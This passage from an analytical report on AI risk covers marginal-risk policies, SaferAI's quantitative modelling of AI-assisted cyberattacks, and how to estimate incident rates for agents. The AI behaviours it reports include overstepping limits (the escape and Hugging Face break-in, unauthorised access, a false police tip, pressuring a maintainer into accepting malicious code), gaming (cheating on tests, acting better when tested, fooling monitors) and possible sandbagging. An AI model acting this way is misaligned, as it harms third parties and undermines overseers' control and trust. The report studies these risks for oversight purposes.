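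The dispute may matter less for most people than it seems to. Davidson accepts that people without capital could lose their influence through ordinary competition, without anyone seizing power. The disagreement is mainly about whether the people at the top would lose theirs too. Davidson has the better case on that point, since Kulveit and colleagues say little about how a small, well-informed group would lose its influence.

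Davidson also argues that society can deal with a gradual problem as it emerges, using more knowledge and better AI. This works if people notice in time and can still act. Kulveit and colleagues expect the process to weaken people's means to act, and there are small signs of how people might fail to notice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research on real conversations with Claude in which users' beliefs, values or actions drifted away from reality, and the users rated those conversations favourably. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) connects such drift with competition, since teams of people and AI that express human values less well but work more efficiently could still take over important work from people.

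Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes things worse. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Countries also differ in their laws and institutions, so a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely.

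The charge is a little too strong, as Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries and asks when stabilising feedback stops being enough. Still, neither account models resistance in detail, which is the most important gap in both. Resistance may not be enough, however. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could stop protests before they start. Resistance also might not be peaceful. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious social conflict, which would make the decline violent rather than smooth.

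### When every release looks only slightly worse

Risk can also climb when a developer compares each release only with its predecessor, as with the purchasing agent whose losses rose by 5% a release. If risk rises by 10% with each release, after ten releases it is $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6, times its original level. A fixed limit of 1.5 times the original level would stop the fifth release.

Risk can grow the same way when companies compare themselves with rivals. Suppose two companies take turns making releases, and each allows its new release to be 10% riskier than the other's latest. After ten releases in total, the risk is again 2.6 times the original, although neither company was ever more than 10% riskier than the other.

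Some developers' safety frameworks judge a system's risk against what rivals have already released. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must then announce the change, judge that it adds little to the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar provision, on the reasoning that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small in that situation. The condition about staying more protective is important because it lets a company lower its safeguards in response to a rival, but never below the rival's.

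The case for marginal risk is that it measures what a decision changes. If a dangerous capability is already freely available, withholding one more model with the same capability prevents little harm and gives up the benefits. A difference in risk is also often easier to measure than an absolute level. For example, in Anthropic's test, its automated check missed 11% of dangerous commands, which looks poor compared with a perfect reviewer but is a large improvement on the testers, who missed 86%. Adding the testers' review to the check would have caught only six more commands out of 1,053.

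But the baseline in this example was a safeguard that had already largely stopped working, so beating it doesn't prove that the result is safe enough. The comparison is also per command, so it doesn't account for how many commands there will be. Dangerous commands would have to become about eight times as common before more of them got past the automated check than past the testers. That is a wide margin, but Anthropic promotes the change partly because it lets agents work for hours without interruption, which could increase the number of commands.

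The more general objection is that when every company treats the others' risk as given, nobody is responsible for the total. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. Such a threshold can stay fixed while products change. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recommend building in a margin of safety. They still support comparison, advising developers to use appropriate base cases to distinguish "minimal" from "substantial" increases in risk. They also criticise company frameworks for concentrating on catastrophic misuse, since they expect the most insidious risks to come from the cumulative effect of AI in critical fields.

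A sensible compromise is to use marginal risk to choose between two options, then check the chosen one against both a baseline from a fixed date and an absolute limit. For harms that accumulate, the baseline has to be the total damage built up by that date. A new purchasing agent that is as harmful as the old one has a marginal risk of zero, but it still adds 2 points of damage a month. If only 5% of the accumulated damage heals each month, the office's total passes 30 points in month 28.

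## How can a risk scenario be given a number?

A fixed limit on risk is of little use unless someone can quantify the risk and compare it with the limit. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites a rule from American aviation that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of non-stop flying. AI companies' limits, by contrast, mostly concern what a model can do, such as which hacking exercises it can solve. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that a capability score is only an input to a risk calculation. The score leaves out who would use the capability, against whom, and how much damage would follow.

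In December 2025, Murray and colleagues, mainly from the research organisation SaferAI, published a six-step method for filling this gap. Analysts choose scenarios, break each one into factors, estimate the risk without AI, pick key risk indicators (measurable quantities that provide evidence about the risk), estimate how AI changes each factor, and combine the estimates. They developed the method for cyberattacks by people who use AI.

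### Four factors that multiply

The expected annual loss from one type of attack is the product of four factors:

$$\text{loss} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

In an invented example, 50 criminal groups send firms false invoices. Each group makes 4 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. That gives 200 attempts, 10 successes and an expected loss of $2 million a year. AI then makes every part of the fraud somewhat easier.

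| Illustration | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 60 | 1.2 | 14% |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 32% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 | 37% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1.25 | 17% |
| Expected annual loss | $2 million | $7.2 million | 3.6 | 100% |

The loss rises 3.6-fold, although no factor doubles. If each factor changed alone, the four increases would be $0.4 million, $1 million, $1.2 million and $0.5 million, a total of $3.1 million. The actual rise is $5.2 million, which is $2.1 million more, because the factors amplify each other. For example, the ten extra groups also make extra attempts.

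SaferAI divides the whole rise among the factors using Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change. It applies them to logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, so each factor's share is the logarithm of its own multiple divided by the logarithm of the total multiple. The share for the chance of success is $\ln 1.6 / \ln 3.6$, or 37%. The shares suggest where a control would help most. Bringing the success rate back to 5% would cut the loss to $4.5 million, while bringing the number of groups back to 50 would cut it only to $6 million.

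### Breaking an attack into steps

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They chose these by combining types of attacker, target and attack method, then narrowing the list. They favoured common attacks and dropped unrealistic ones, near-duplicates, and any where they expected AI to make little difference.

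The chance of success is usually the hardest factor to judge in one go, so assessors split it into steps. Two standard diagrams help with this. An **event tree** starts from a first event, such as a break-in, and branches forwards depending on whether each later step succeeds or fails. A **fault tree** starts from the bad outcome and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

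In a fault tree, an AND gate joins steps that must all succeed, and their probabilities multiply. An OR gate joins alternatives, any one of which is enough. If the alternatives are independent and have probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_m$, the chance that at least one works is

$$P = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-p_j)$$

Suppose the invoice fraudsters first need to get into a supplier's email account. Guessing the password works 20% of the time and tricking an employee works 25%, so at least one works $1 - 0.8 \times 0.75 = 40\%$ of the time. If one false invoice in eight then gets paid, the overall chance of success is the 5% in the table. SaferAI adds a CHOICE gate for alternatives that exclude each other, such as sending stolen data out over the network or having an insider carry it out on a USB stick.

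How finely to split an attack is debatable. Small steps are easier for experts to judge and more likely to match an existing test. But every split leaves out routes that an expert might have included in a broader estimate. And if experts imagine different routes, their combined numbers may not describe any coherent attack. Murray and colleagues stop splitting once an expert can estimate the step. Jackson and colleagues, whose paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, list the level of detail among the field's open questions.

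### A baseline for ransomware

The baseline is the risk when attackers get no useful help from AI. Murray and colleagues publish their full reasoning for the baseline in one of the nine scenarios. In that scenario, a group of about ten criminals breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through unpatched software. They copy its data, encrypt its systems and demand around $100,000, threatening to publish the data if the company refuses.

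Nobody has counted such groups, so the estimate starts from about 700 "affiliates", people and groups who rent ransomware from its developers. Murray and colleagues assume that 200 of them are groups of the right kind and that 40% of those target companies of this size. About 40% of the remaining groups both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those get in through software flaws. This leaves about ten groups (plausible range 1 to 40). Each makes around 200 attempts a year (range 75 to 500).

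| Step in the attack | Most likely chance of success | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% | 25–90% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Mapping the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collecting data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keeping contact with the malware | 90% | 80–100% |
| Sending the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
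| Encrypting the systems | 80% | 60–90% |
| Getting paid | 30% | 15–50% |

Multiplying the most likely values gives a 6% chance that the technical attack works and a 2% chance that it also brings in a ransom. At 200 attempts a year, a group would collect about four ransoms. But when Murray and colleagues estimated the number of attempts, they considered that a group might need about 12 ransoms a year to stay motivated, and they assumed that 10% of technical attacks work. These figures don't fit together well. An advantage of the method is that readers can find such a mismatch, which they couldn't do if the report had called the risk "moderate".

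Outside experts checked the baselines. To test whether this review was more than a formality, the SaferAI team secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. The test covered only one reviewer, but it is more reassuring than a sign-off alone.

### From test scores to attack rates

SaferAI next estimates how AI changes each factor. There is little direct evidence, so it uses scores on two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people for reporting them. SaferAI looks for benchmarks that researchers widely accept, that resemble the attack, and on which the best models still score well below the maximum.

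The team ranks the tasks by difficulty. For some of them, it asks experts what would follow if that task were the hardest an AI could reliably solve. For example, experts might estimate how likely a criminal group with that AI would be to break into a network. Their answers link test scores to risk, so analysts can place any new model on the resulting scale.

Models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result available to the team came from a model that solved five of the 47 tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. The team's formula placed the model at 14th. Experts therefore judged a hypothetical model that could solve only the 14 easiest tasks, while the real one had solved two of those and three much harder ones.

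SaferAI collects the estimates with a procedure called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a version of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after discussing them. Each expert first works alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the true value lies within the range. Asking for the extremes as well as a best guess is meant to reduce overconfidence. The experts then discuss their reasons and revise their numbers separately, and the organisers combine the results. In this study, forecasters with a strong record of accurate predictions led the discussion.

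The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each had to give 50 sets of estimates for the ransomware scenario alone, so they covered only that scenario. Their discussion shows that the numbers depend on assumptions about how new groups would get started. Some thought AI would bring few new groups into ransomware, because the main obstacle isn't technical. For example, LockBit, once a leading ransomware service, required new affiliates to deposit one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to use old, freely available ransomware code instead of a service.

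For all nine scenarios, the team also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attacks, were as much as 70% lower. It also sometimes predicted that an AI able to solve a harder task would help attackers less, which can't be right, because by assumption this AI can solve all the easier tasks too.

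### Combining the estimates

Multiplying the chances of each step can give a badly wrong answer if the steps share a cause. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of two steps 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. Each step then has an average success rate of 50%, so multiplying gives 25%. But the true chance of completing both steps is 41%, because the attackers who manage the first step are mostly the skilled ones, who usually manage the second too.

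A **Bayesian network**, a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects, can represent this. Each item has a probability that depends on the items pointing to it. Here, an arrow would run from "skill" to each of the two steps. Jackson and colleagues add that analysts can update the network when a new test result or incident comes in. The drawback is that an item with ten yes-or-no causes can require 1,024 separate probabilities.

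SaferAI keeps its networks simple. It asks experts for the chance that each step succeeds given that the previous one did, which accounts for much of the dependence between steps if the experts actually assume that earlier success when they estimate. It doesn't link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although an easier crime would probably attract more criminals.

The last step is **Monte Carlo simulation**, which carries the uncertainty in each factor through to the total. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the loss. It repeats this many times and plots the results. Because all the values in a round come from one expert, an expert's optimism about one factor stays combined with their optimism about the others.

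The simulation also corrects for lopsided ranges. For quantities, SaferAI uses a distribution whose mean is

$$\text{mean} = \frac{\text{lowest} + 4 \times \text{most likely} + \text{highest}}{6}$$

In the invoice example, suppose the most likely number of attempts per group is 6, but the actual number could be anywhere from 2 to 22. The mean is then 8, and the expected loss is $9.6 million instead of $7.2 million. A calculation that used only the most likely values would miss a quarter of the expected loss.

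The resulting curve describes uncertainty about the average annual loss. It doesn't show how much losses vary from year to year, so it is not the kind of risk curve Kaplan and Garrick wanted. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance of losses above a certain amount, and that rare, enormous losses need a separate model.

### What the nine scenarios show

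The simulated specialists' estimates imply that the AI of October 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios:

| Scenario | Attacker | Estimated change in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | One amateur | Largest rise |
| Data theft with bought passwords | One to three people | Rise |
| Stealing passwords to sell | One to three people | Rise |
| Flooding a website with traffic | Crime syndicate | Rise |
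| Ransomware, small or medium company | Crime syndicate | Rise |
| Ransomware, large company | Crime syndicate | Fall |
| Sabotage of a regional power company | State-level institution | Rise |
| Sabotage of a major power company | State-level institution | Rise |
| Military espionage | Top unit of a leading state | Fall |

For an AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks, the estimates are significantly higher still. No single factor drives the increase in every scenario, and AI does not consistently help either weak or strong attackers more. The number of attempts per attacker is never the main driver, partly because more attempts raise the risk of getting caught.

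The team had selected attacks that it expected AI to help with, so the result of seven out of nine is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general. Phishing, which has the largest rise, is also among the scenarios the two benchmarks fit worst, because neither tests persuasion.

The two falls are doubtful as well. The simulated specialists thought that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the mean even when nobody expects a change. Suppose the best guess is 10 groups both with and without AI, but the range is 1 to 40 in the baseline and 8 to 12 with AI. By the formula above, the mean falls from 13.5 to 10, an apparent drop of 26%. The same effect may have made some of the rises look too small.

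The size of the increase is much less certain than its direction. On the ransomware scenario, the human experts' increases were sometimes more than ten times the simulated specialists'. A minority of very high values skewed the human estimates so much that their mean lay above the middle half of the simulated results. Experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Ideally, an expert whose estimate is far from the others' would give a wider range, but the correlation between an estimate's distance from the others and the width of its range averaged only 0.38, and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts.

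Some of the study's simplifications exaggerate the risk. It assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't respond with better tools. Leaving out rare, enormous losses understates the risk, as does the caution of the simulated specialists. Murray and colleagues write that they "do not recommend making use of the exact numbers for decision-making". They consider the results suitable for comparisons, such as deciding which attacks to defend against first. Such comparisons seem reasonable within a scenario, where the same estimators judged every step, but they are riskier between scenarios, because the problem with the ranges affects some scenarios more than others.

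### Can anyone check the predictions?

The benchmark levels in the study are out of date. The best Cybench score rose from about 20% to 55% between February and October 2025, and models have improved greatly since. The estimates for an AI that solves every task are therefore probably a better guide to late 2026 than the ones for October 2025, at least where they depend on Cybench. The method's results also go out of date quickly because once models can solve the hardest task on the scale, every stronger model gets the same risk estimate. The analysts then need to find a new benchmark and consult the experts again.

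Murray and colleagues make a prediction that incident data could contradict. They expect that once AI saturates BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out substantially more ransomware attacks that combine theft with encryption. They think the rise should be large enough for firms that track cybercrime to notice.

More ransomware in 2026 would fit this prediction but could easily have other causes. After police disrupted LockBit in February 2024, the number of groups listing victims rose from 43 to 68. Clop, another ransomware group, increasingly steals data without encrypting it, so the kind of attack in the prediction could become rarer even as criminals become more productive. The prediction also concerns attacks per group, and the number of groups in the baseline ranges from 1 to 40. AI capabilities and attack rates change at the same time, so it is hard to link a rise in attacks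 to any particular level of capability. It would be more informative if attacks did not rise at all, because that would be hard to reconcile with the prediction without a good explanation.

A controlled experiment would be a better test. Researchers could give some participants an AI and others none, and measure how often each group completes a step of an attack. SaferAI hopes to register its predictions before such experiments take place. The experiments could test the probabilities of individual steps, but not how many criminals would start using the AI.

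Jackson and colleagues, who include several SaferAI researchers, treat validation as one of the main unsolved problems. They find no consensus on what good AI risk modelling looks like, even though the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" methods. They also list as open questions who should build the models, who should check them and how much to publish. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers build the models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Developers have the most information but also the most to gain from a low number, so this arrangement depends heavily on the auditors.

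Touzet and colleagues also note that all five industries they studied, which include nuclear power and finance, combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. Such guarantees are hard to give for a language model's behaviour but easier to give for the systems around it. For example, if the bank refuses any card payment above €500, the office knows that its purchasing agent can't spend more than that in a single payment, without having to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes.

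### Harms without an attacker or a baseline

Murray and colleagues designed their method for risks with an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. They do not claim that it works for diffuse harms that cascade over time, such as disruption of the labour market. When an office's buyers slowly lose the ability to judge a price, for example, there are no attempts to count and therefore no success rate to estimate.

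Bayesian networks are also a poor fit for gradual harms, because their arrows can't form a loop and gradual harms often involve feedback. For example, buyers who know less hand over more work, and then know even less. Analysts can get around this by copying the network for each month and drawing arrows from one month to the next. They would then need estimates of how fast skills fade and recover, which current research can't provide. SaferAI's models also cover only one year, while the office's loss of knowledge in the earlier illustration took 28 months to become critical. A one-year model that counted only the final harm would put that risk at zero.

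Murray and colleagues believe their method can also cover loss of control over an AI, since it is possible to describe the steps by which an agent might escape supervision. However, the method measures how much AI adds to an existing risk, and this risk is zero without AI. "3.6 times the baseline" therefore has no meaning, and there are no past cases from which to start an estimate. The experts would have to estimate the absolute risk directly. If a model deliberately did badly on the tests used as indicators, every estimate based on them would be too low.

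Any new risk lacks this baseline, including far less dramatic ones such as payments triggered by hidden instructions on a web page. The office could test its agent on a few hundred such pages and measure how often the agent pays. That would give an estimate of how likely an attack is to succeed, but the office would still have to guess how many people will try one.

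## How often do agents in use cause harm?

The office can't learn from tests how many people will try to trick its purchasing agent, or how often the agent will go wrong in ordinary work. Those figures have to come from records of real use. AI developers disclosed many incidents in 2026, some of them serious, but nearly all came from testing, and they can't be used to calculate how often agents go wrong in real use.

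### What a rate needs

A frequency estimate needs a defined event, a count of those events, a measure of exposure such as tasks or hours, and the chance of detecting an event when it happens:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{events found}}{\text{exposure} \times \text{chance of detection}}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that the office finds 3 wrong payments in 6,000 orders. If it notices only half of all wrong payments, the estimated rate is 1 in 1,000 orders, twice the rate from the raw count. The office might find 50 if it also counts paying the right supplier a day late as a wrong payment.

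Public databases mostly supply a count of incidents, and even that is unreliable. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that draws on news articles and uses AI to write summaries. On 21 July 2026 it published *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), about a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. By 6 August, when *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026) appeared, the monitor had at least five entries on the same break-in. Another entry, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), is about a company reorganisation. The number of entries therefore partly reflects press coverage.

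### What happened in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented collection of incidents, Bouke's *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), covers 22 cases from January 2025 to September 2026 in which an agent caused or attempted something outside the scope its operator had approved. Twenty-one came from evaluations, internal tests and training. The only one in deployment was the deletion of a production database in July 2025, which matches the Replit case. According to Bouke, the agent took a prohibited course of action and continued instead of stopping, and its permissions on the live database allowed the deletion.

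The Hugging Face break-in was the largest case. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) summarises an outside investigation, which found that about 1,200 agents shared a message board and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI had missed chances to spot the activity since late May. Someone compiling an incident database could reasonably count the break-in as one incident or as about 700, one for each agent that took part.

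Anthropic later reported four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, also found agents targeting real people and organisations during one of its evaluations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent invented online identities to press a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

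In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data and worked around limits on a tool. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

In the most publicised of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip. The tip mentioned someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) explains that Claude's instructions prohibited destructive submissions but did not prohibit submitting forms in general. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026)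 reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, and that they then found the tip in their records, marked as spam. The police called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable".

The spam filter prevented harm by keeping detectives from wasting time on the tip, but it also removed the recipient's best chance of noticing the incident. If Anthropic had not searched its own logs, the event would probably be missing from every count.

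### Counts without a common denominator

Some disclosures do include a measure of exposure, but each uses a different one.

| Record | Event | Count | Exposure | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouke | Actual or attempted effect outside the approved scope | 22 incidents | None | Unknown |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity incidents | Unauthorised access to real outside systems | 4 incidents in 7 runs | 141,000 transcripts, later 481 million | Unknown; the first scan missed one incident |
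| AISI | Action beyond the scope of the test | 19 actions in 10 runs | 122 runs | Unknown, although AISI reviewed every run |

Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six runs, or one run in 23,500. It later found a fourth incident in transcripts the scan had missed, and widened the search to 481 million transcripts of many kinds. With seven affected runs in total, the apparent rate became one in 69 million. It fell almost 3,000-fold because the wider search included many transcripts of work where this kind of break-in was hardly possible.

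The rate from AISI's figures, 8% of runs, is high partly because AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off safety filters, and because some prompts misled agents into believing the task had no permitted solution. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The 10 runs also weren't independent, since later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

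### The UN panel and its critics

The UN General Assembly's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the Hugging Face case in September 2026. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can keep control of more capable agents. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, named three conditions that had come together: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

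The panel did not estimate the likelihood of a severe loss of control and made no recommendations. Its page on the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. The panel cites aviation, where incident reporting is routine, as one model. Incident reporting is a sensible response to the gaps in the table, although reports alone would provide only the number of incidents.

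*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery about models. It argues that the agents did what their set-up encouraged, and that holding companies liable would address the problem without relying on contested claims about catastrophe. Bouke's audit partly supports this view, because open internet access played a part in 19 of the 22 incidents. But the choice of model also matters. In AISI's evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. Even if the company is fully responsible in both cases, estimating how often agents cause harm requires knowing which model it used.

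### Why a test result is not a rate per step

Evaluations usually report the share of runs in which an agent acted outside its scope within a fixed number of steps. Bouke shows why that share doesn't apply to longer or shorter tasks. At each attempt, an agent can complete the task as approved, stop safely (for example, by asking a person for help), cause an effect outside its scope, or continue. In statistics, the hazard of an ending is the chance that it happens at a given attempt, provided the run hasn't already ended. This is unrelated to the hazards in a risk register.

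Let $e$ be the hazard of an out-of-scope effect and $h$ the hazard of the run ending in any way. If both stay constant, the chance of an out-of-scope effect within $K$ attempts is

$$F(K) = \frac{e}{h}\left[1-(1-h)^K\right]$$

If nothing else can end the run, $h$ equals $e$, and the formula reduces to the earlier one for repeated risks. A hazard of 0.1% per step then gives a 9.5% chance of an out-of-scope effect over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. In the illustration below, nothing else can end agent A's run, while agent B has a higher hazard but often finishes or stops.

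| Illustration | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard of an out-of-scope effect per step | 0.1% | 0.24% |
| Chance of finishing or stopping safely per step | 0% | 2% |
| Out-of-scope effect within 10 steps | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Out-of-scope effect within 100 steps | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| Out-of-scope effect within 1,000 steps | 63% | 11% |

These agents look equally risky in a test limited to 100 steps. With a limit of 10 steps, B looks twice as risky as A, but over 1,000 steps A is about six times as risky as B, because B has almost always finished or stopped long before then.

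According to hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic found through monitoring that its Mythos Preview model circumvented restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single output from the model, and a long task can take many, so the rate per task could be much higher.

To calculate the hazards, testers have to record when each run ended and why. None of the 102 evaluations that Bouke audited published everything this calculation needs. Seventy-nine didn't separate runs that hit the limit from other failures, and only 26 fully recorded safe stopping as a separate outcome. The evaluations also measured attempts in 17 different units, from tool calls to minutes.

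Bouke acknowledges that real hazards are unlikely to stay constant. They depend heavily on the task. In the Hugging Face case, Bouke calculates that tasks no model had solved were about 47 times as likely to come up on the agents' message board as the others. Hazards also depend on whether the agent can decline a task or refer it to a person. Bouke cites a test in which GPT-5 cheated on 54% of contradictory coding tasks, but on 9% when it could flag a task for a person. One early Claude model tried to abandon its exercise, but the abort command didn't work. A rate from tests full of impossible tasks could therefore be far too high for an office that orders ordinary paper, and too low for one that often asks for discontinued products and gives the agent no way to decline.

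### What does a clean record prove?

Suppose the purchasing agent has completed 3,000 orders without a harmful mistake. The rate could be zero, but it could also be low enough for 3,000 orders to go well by luck. If each order has a probability $p$ of failure, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent orders is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence:

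$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the **rule of three**. For 3,000 orders, the upper limit is about 0.1%, the same as agent A's hazard per step. The office therefore can't rule out a 63% chance of at least one harmful mistake in its next 1,000 orders. It would need three million orders without a harmful mistake to bring the limit down to one in a million.

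The rule assumes that the office noticed every failure. If it notices only half, the limit doubles to 0.2%. The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble future work, so 3,000 repeat orders from one supplier are weak evidence of how the agent would handle a new supplier.

Real counts of zero also need to be turned into upper limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company found no case of a model breaking out of its standard test environment to reach outside systems in the recent internal evaluations it checked. Calculating an upper limit from that result requires the number of independent runs and the share of breakouts the monitors catch. That share can be lowest for the worst cases. When Anthropic tried one set of monitors on its earlier incidents, they missed the incident the company found most worrying, because the model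 had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated and the monitors treated that description as true.

### New models and artificial tests

A clean record also applies only to the model that was used. Anthropic rebuilt one of its incidents as a simulation and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. An office that switched models after 3,000 clean orders would have to start counting again, or argue that the new model is at least as safe. Yearly incident totals are also hard to compare, because the amount of work agents do changes. If incidents double while agents do four times as much work, the rate of incidents halves.

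Tests could fill the gap more quickly than waiting for incidents, but they may exaggerate the risk when testers remove safeguards. An OpenAI spokesperson made this point about an incident at an outside testing company, in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Tests may also understate the risk when a model recognises a test and behaves better. Anthropic's report on Haiku 4.5, the model that later sent the false police tip, says it often showed signs of knowing it was in a test during one set of extreme scenarios. Anthropic therefore didn't trust the results to represent real situations, according to the report, which the software developer Willison quotes.

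Even the improvement from 80% to 30% is uncertain. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. They might act more carefully in a real environment, or they might wrongly assume that it is simulated too.

### Missing reports and near misses

Public incidents are probably a small fraction of the total. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models took problematic steps. Many were not public, and most caused no known real-world harm. The number is less surprising given that companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. At a rate of 2%, a million runs would produce 20,000 episodes. The number also includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so it is a poor measure of harm to customers.

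Reporting delays also distort the trend. An OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026, OpenAI detected this on 11 August, and the public learned of it on 24 September. A chart of incidents by date will tend to show a fall in the latest months because some recent incidents have not yet been found or disclosed.

Harm is easier to find in tests than at work, so Bouke's single deployment case does not show that agents are safer at work. AI developers keep transcripts of their tests and can search millions of them. A small firm may not keep its agent's logs, may attribute a strange order to a clerk, and has little reason to publicise a loss. Bouke recommends that every incident report give the dates of the event, its detection and its disclosure, and say whether the agent could have completed the task properly and whether it had a way to stop. If reports also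 gave the number of tasks the agent had performed, they would be far more useful to insurers and others estimating incident rates.

Near misses provide evidence before anyone is harmed. Bouke splits the hazard of an out-of-scope effect into the chance that the agent attempts one and the chance that its surroundings let the attempt succeed. In one evaluation, agents attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs but succeeded in only 3. Incident reports normally describe successful attempts and omit blocked ones, and only 23 of the 102 evaluations distinguished attempts from successes.

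Blocked attempts can also show a gradual increase in risk that incident counts would miss. Suppose the purchasing agent attempts 10 forbidden payments in January and 40 in June, and the bank blocks 999 in every 1,000. The office would most likely lose no money in either month, even though its risk had quadrupled. The bank's list of refused payments would show the increase.

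## Can the risk be priced action by action?

When a bank refuses a forbidden payment, it judges a single action just before the money moves. Several research groups want to extend this kind of check to everything an agent does. A program placed between the agent and its tools can check a payment's exact amount and recipient, along with everything the agent has already done in the task, whereas people assessing the agent before deployment have to guess which actions it will take.

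### What would an action cost?

A simple way to price an action's risk is to multiply the chance of harm by the size of the loss and by the share of it that nobody can recover.

| Illustration: action by the purchasing agent | Chance of harm | Loss | Share that is irreversible | Price |
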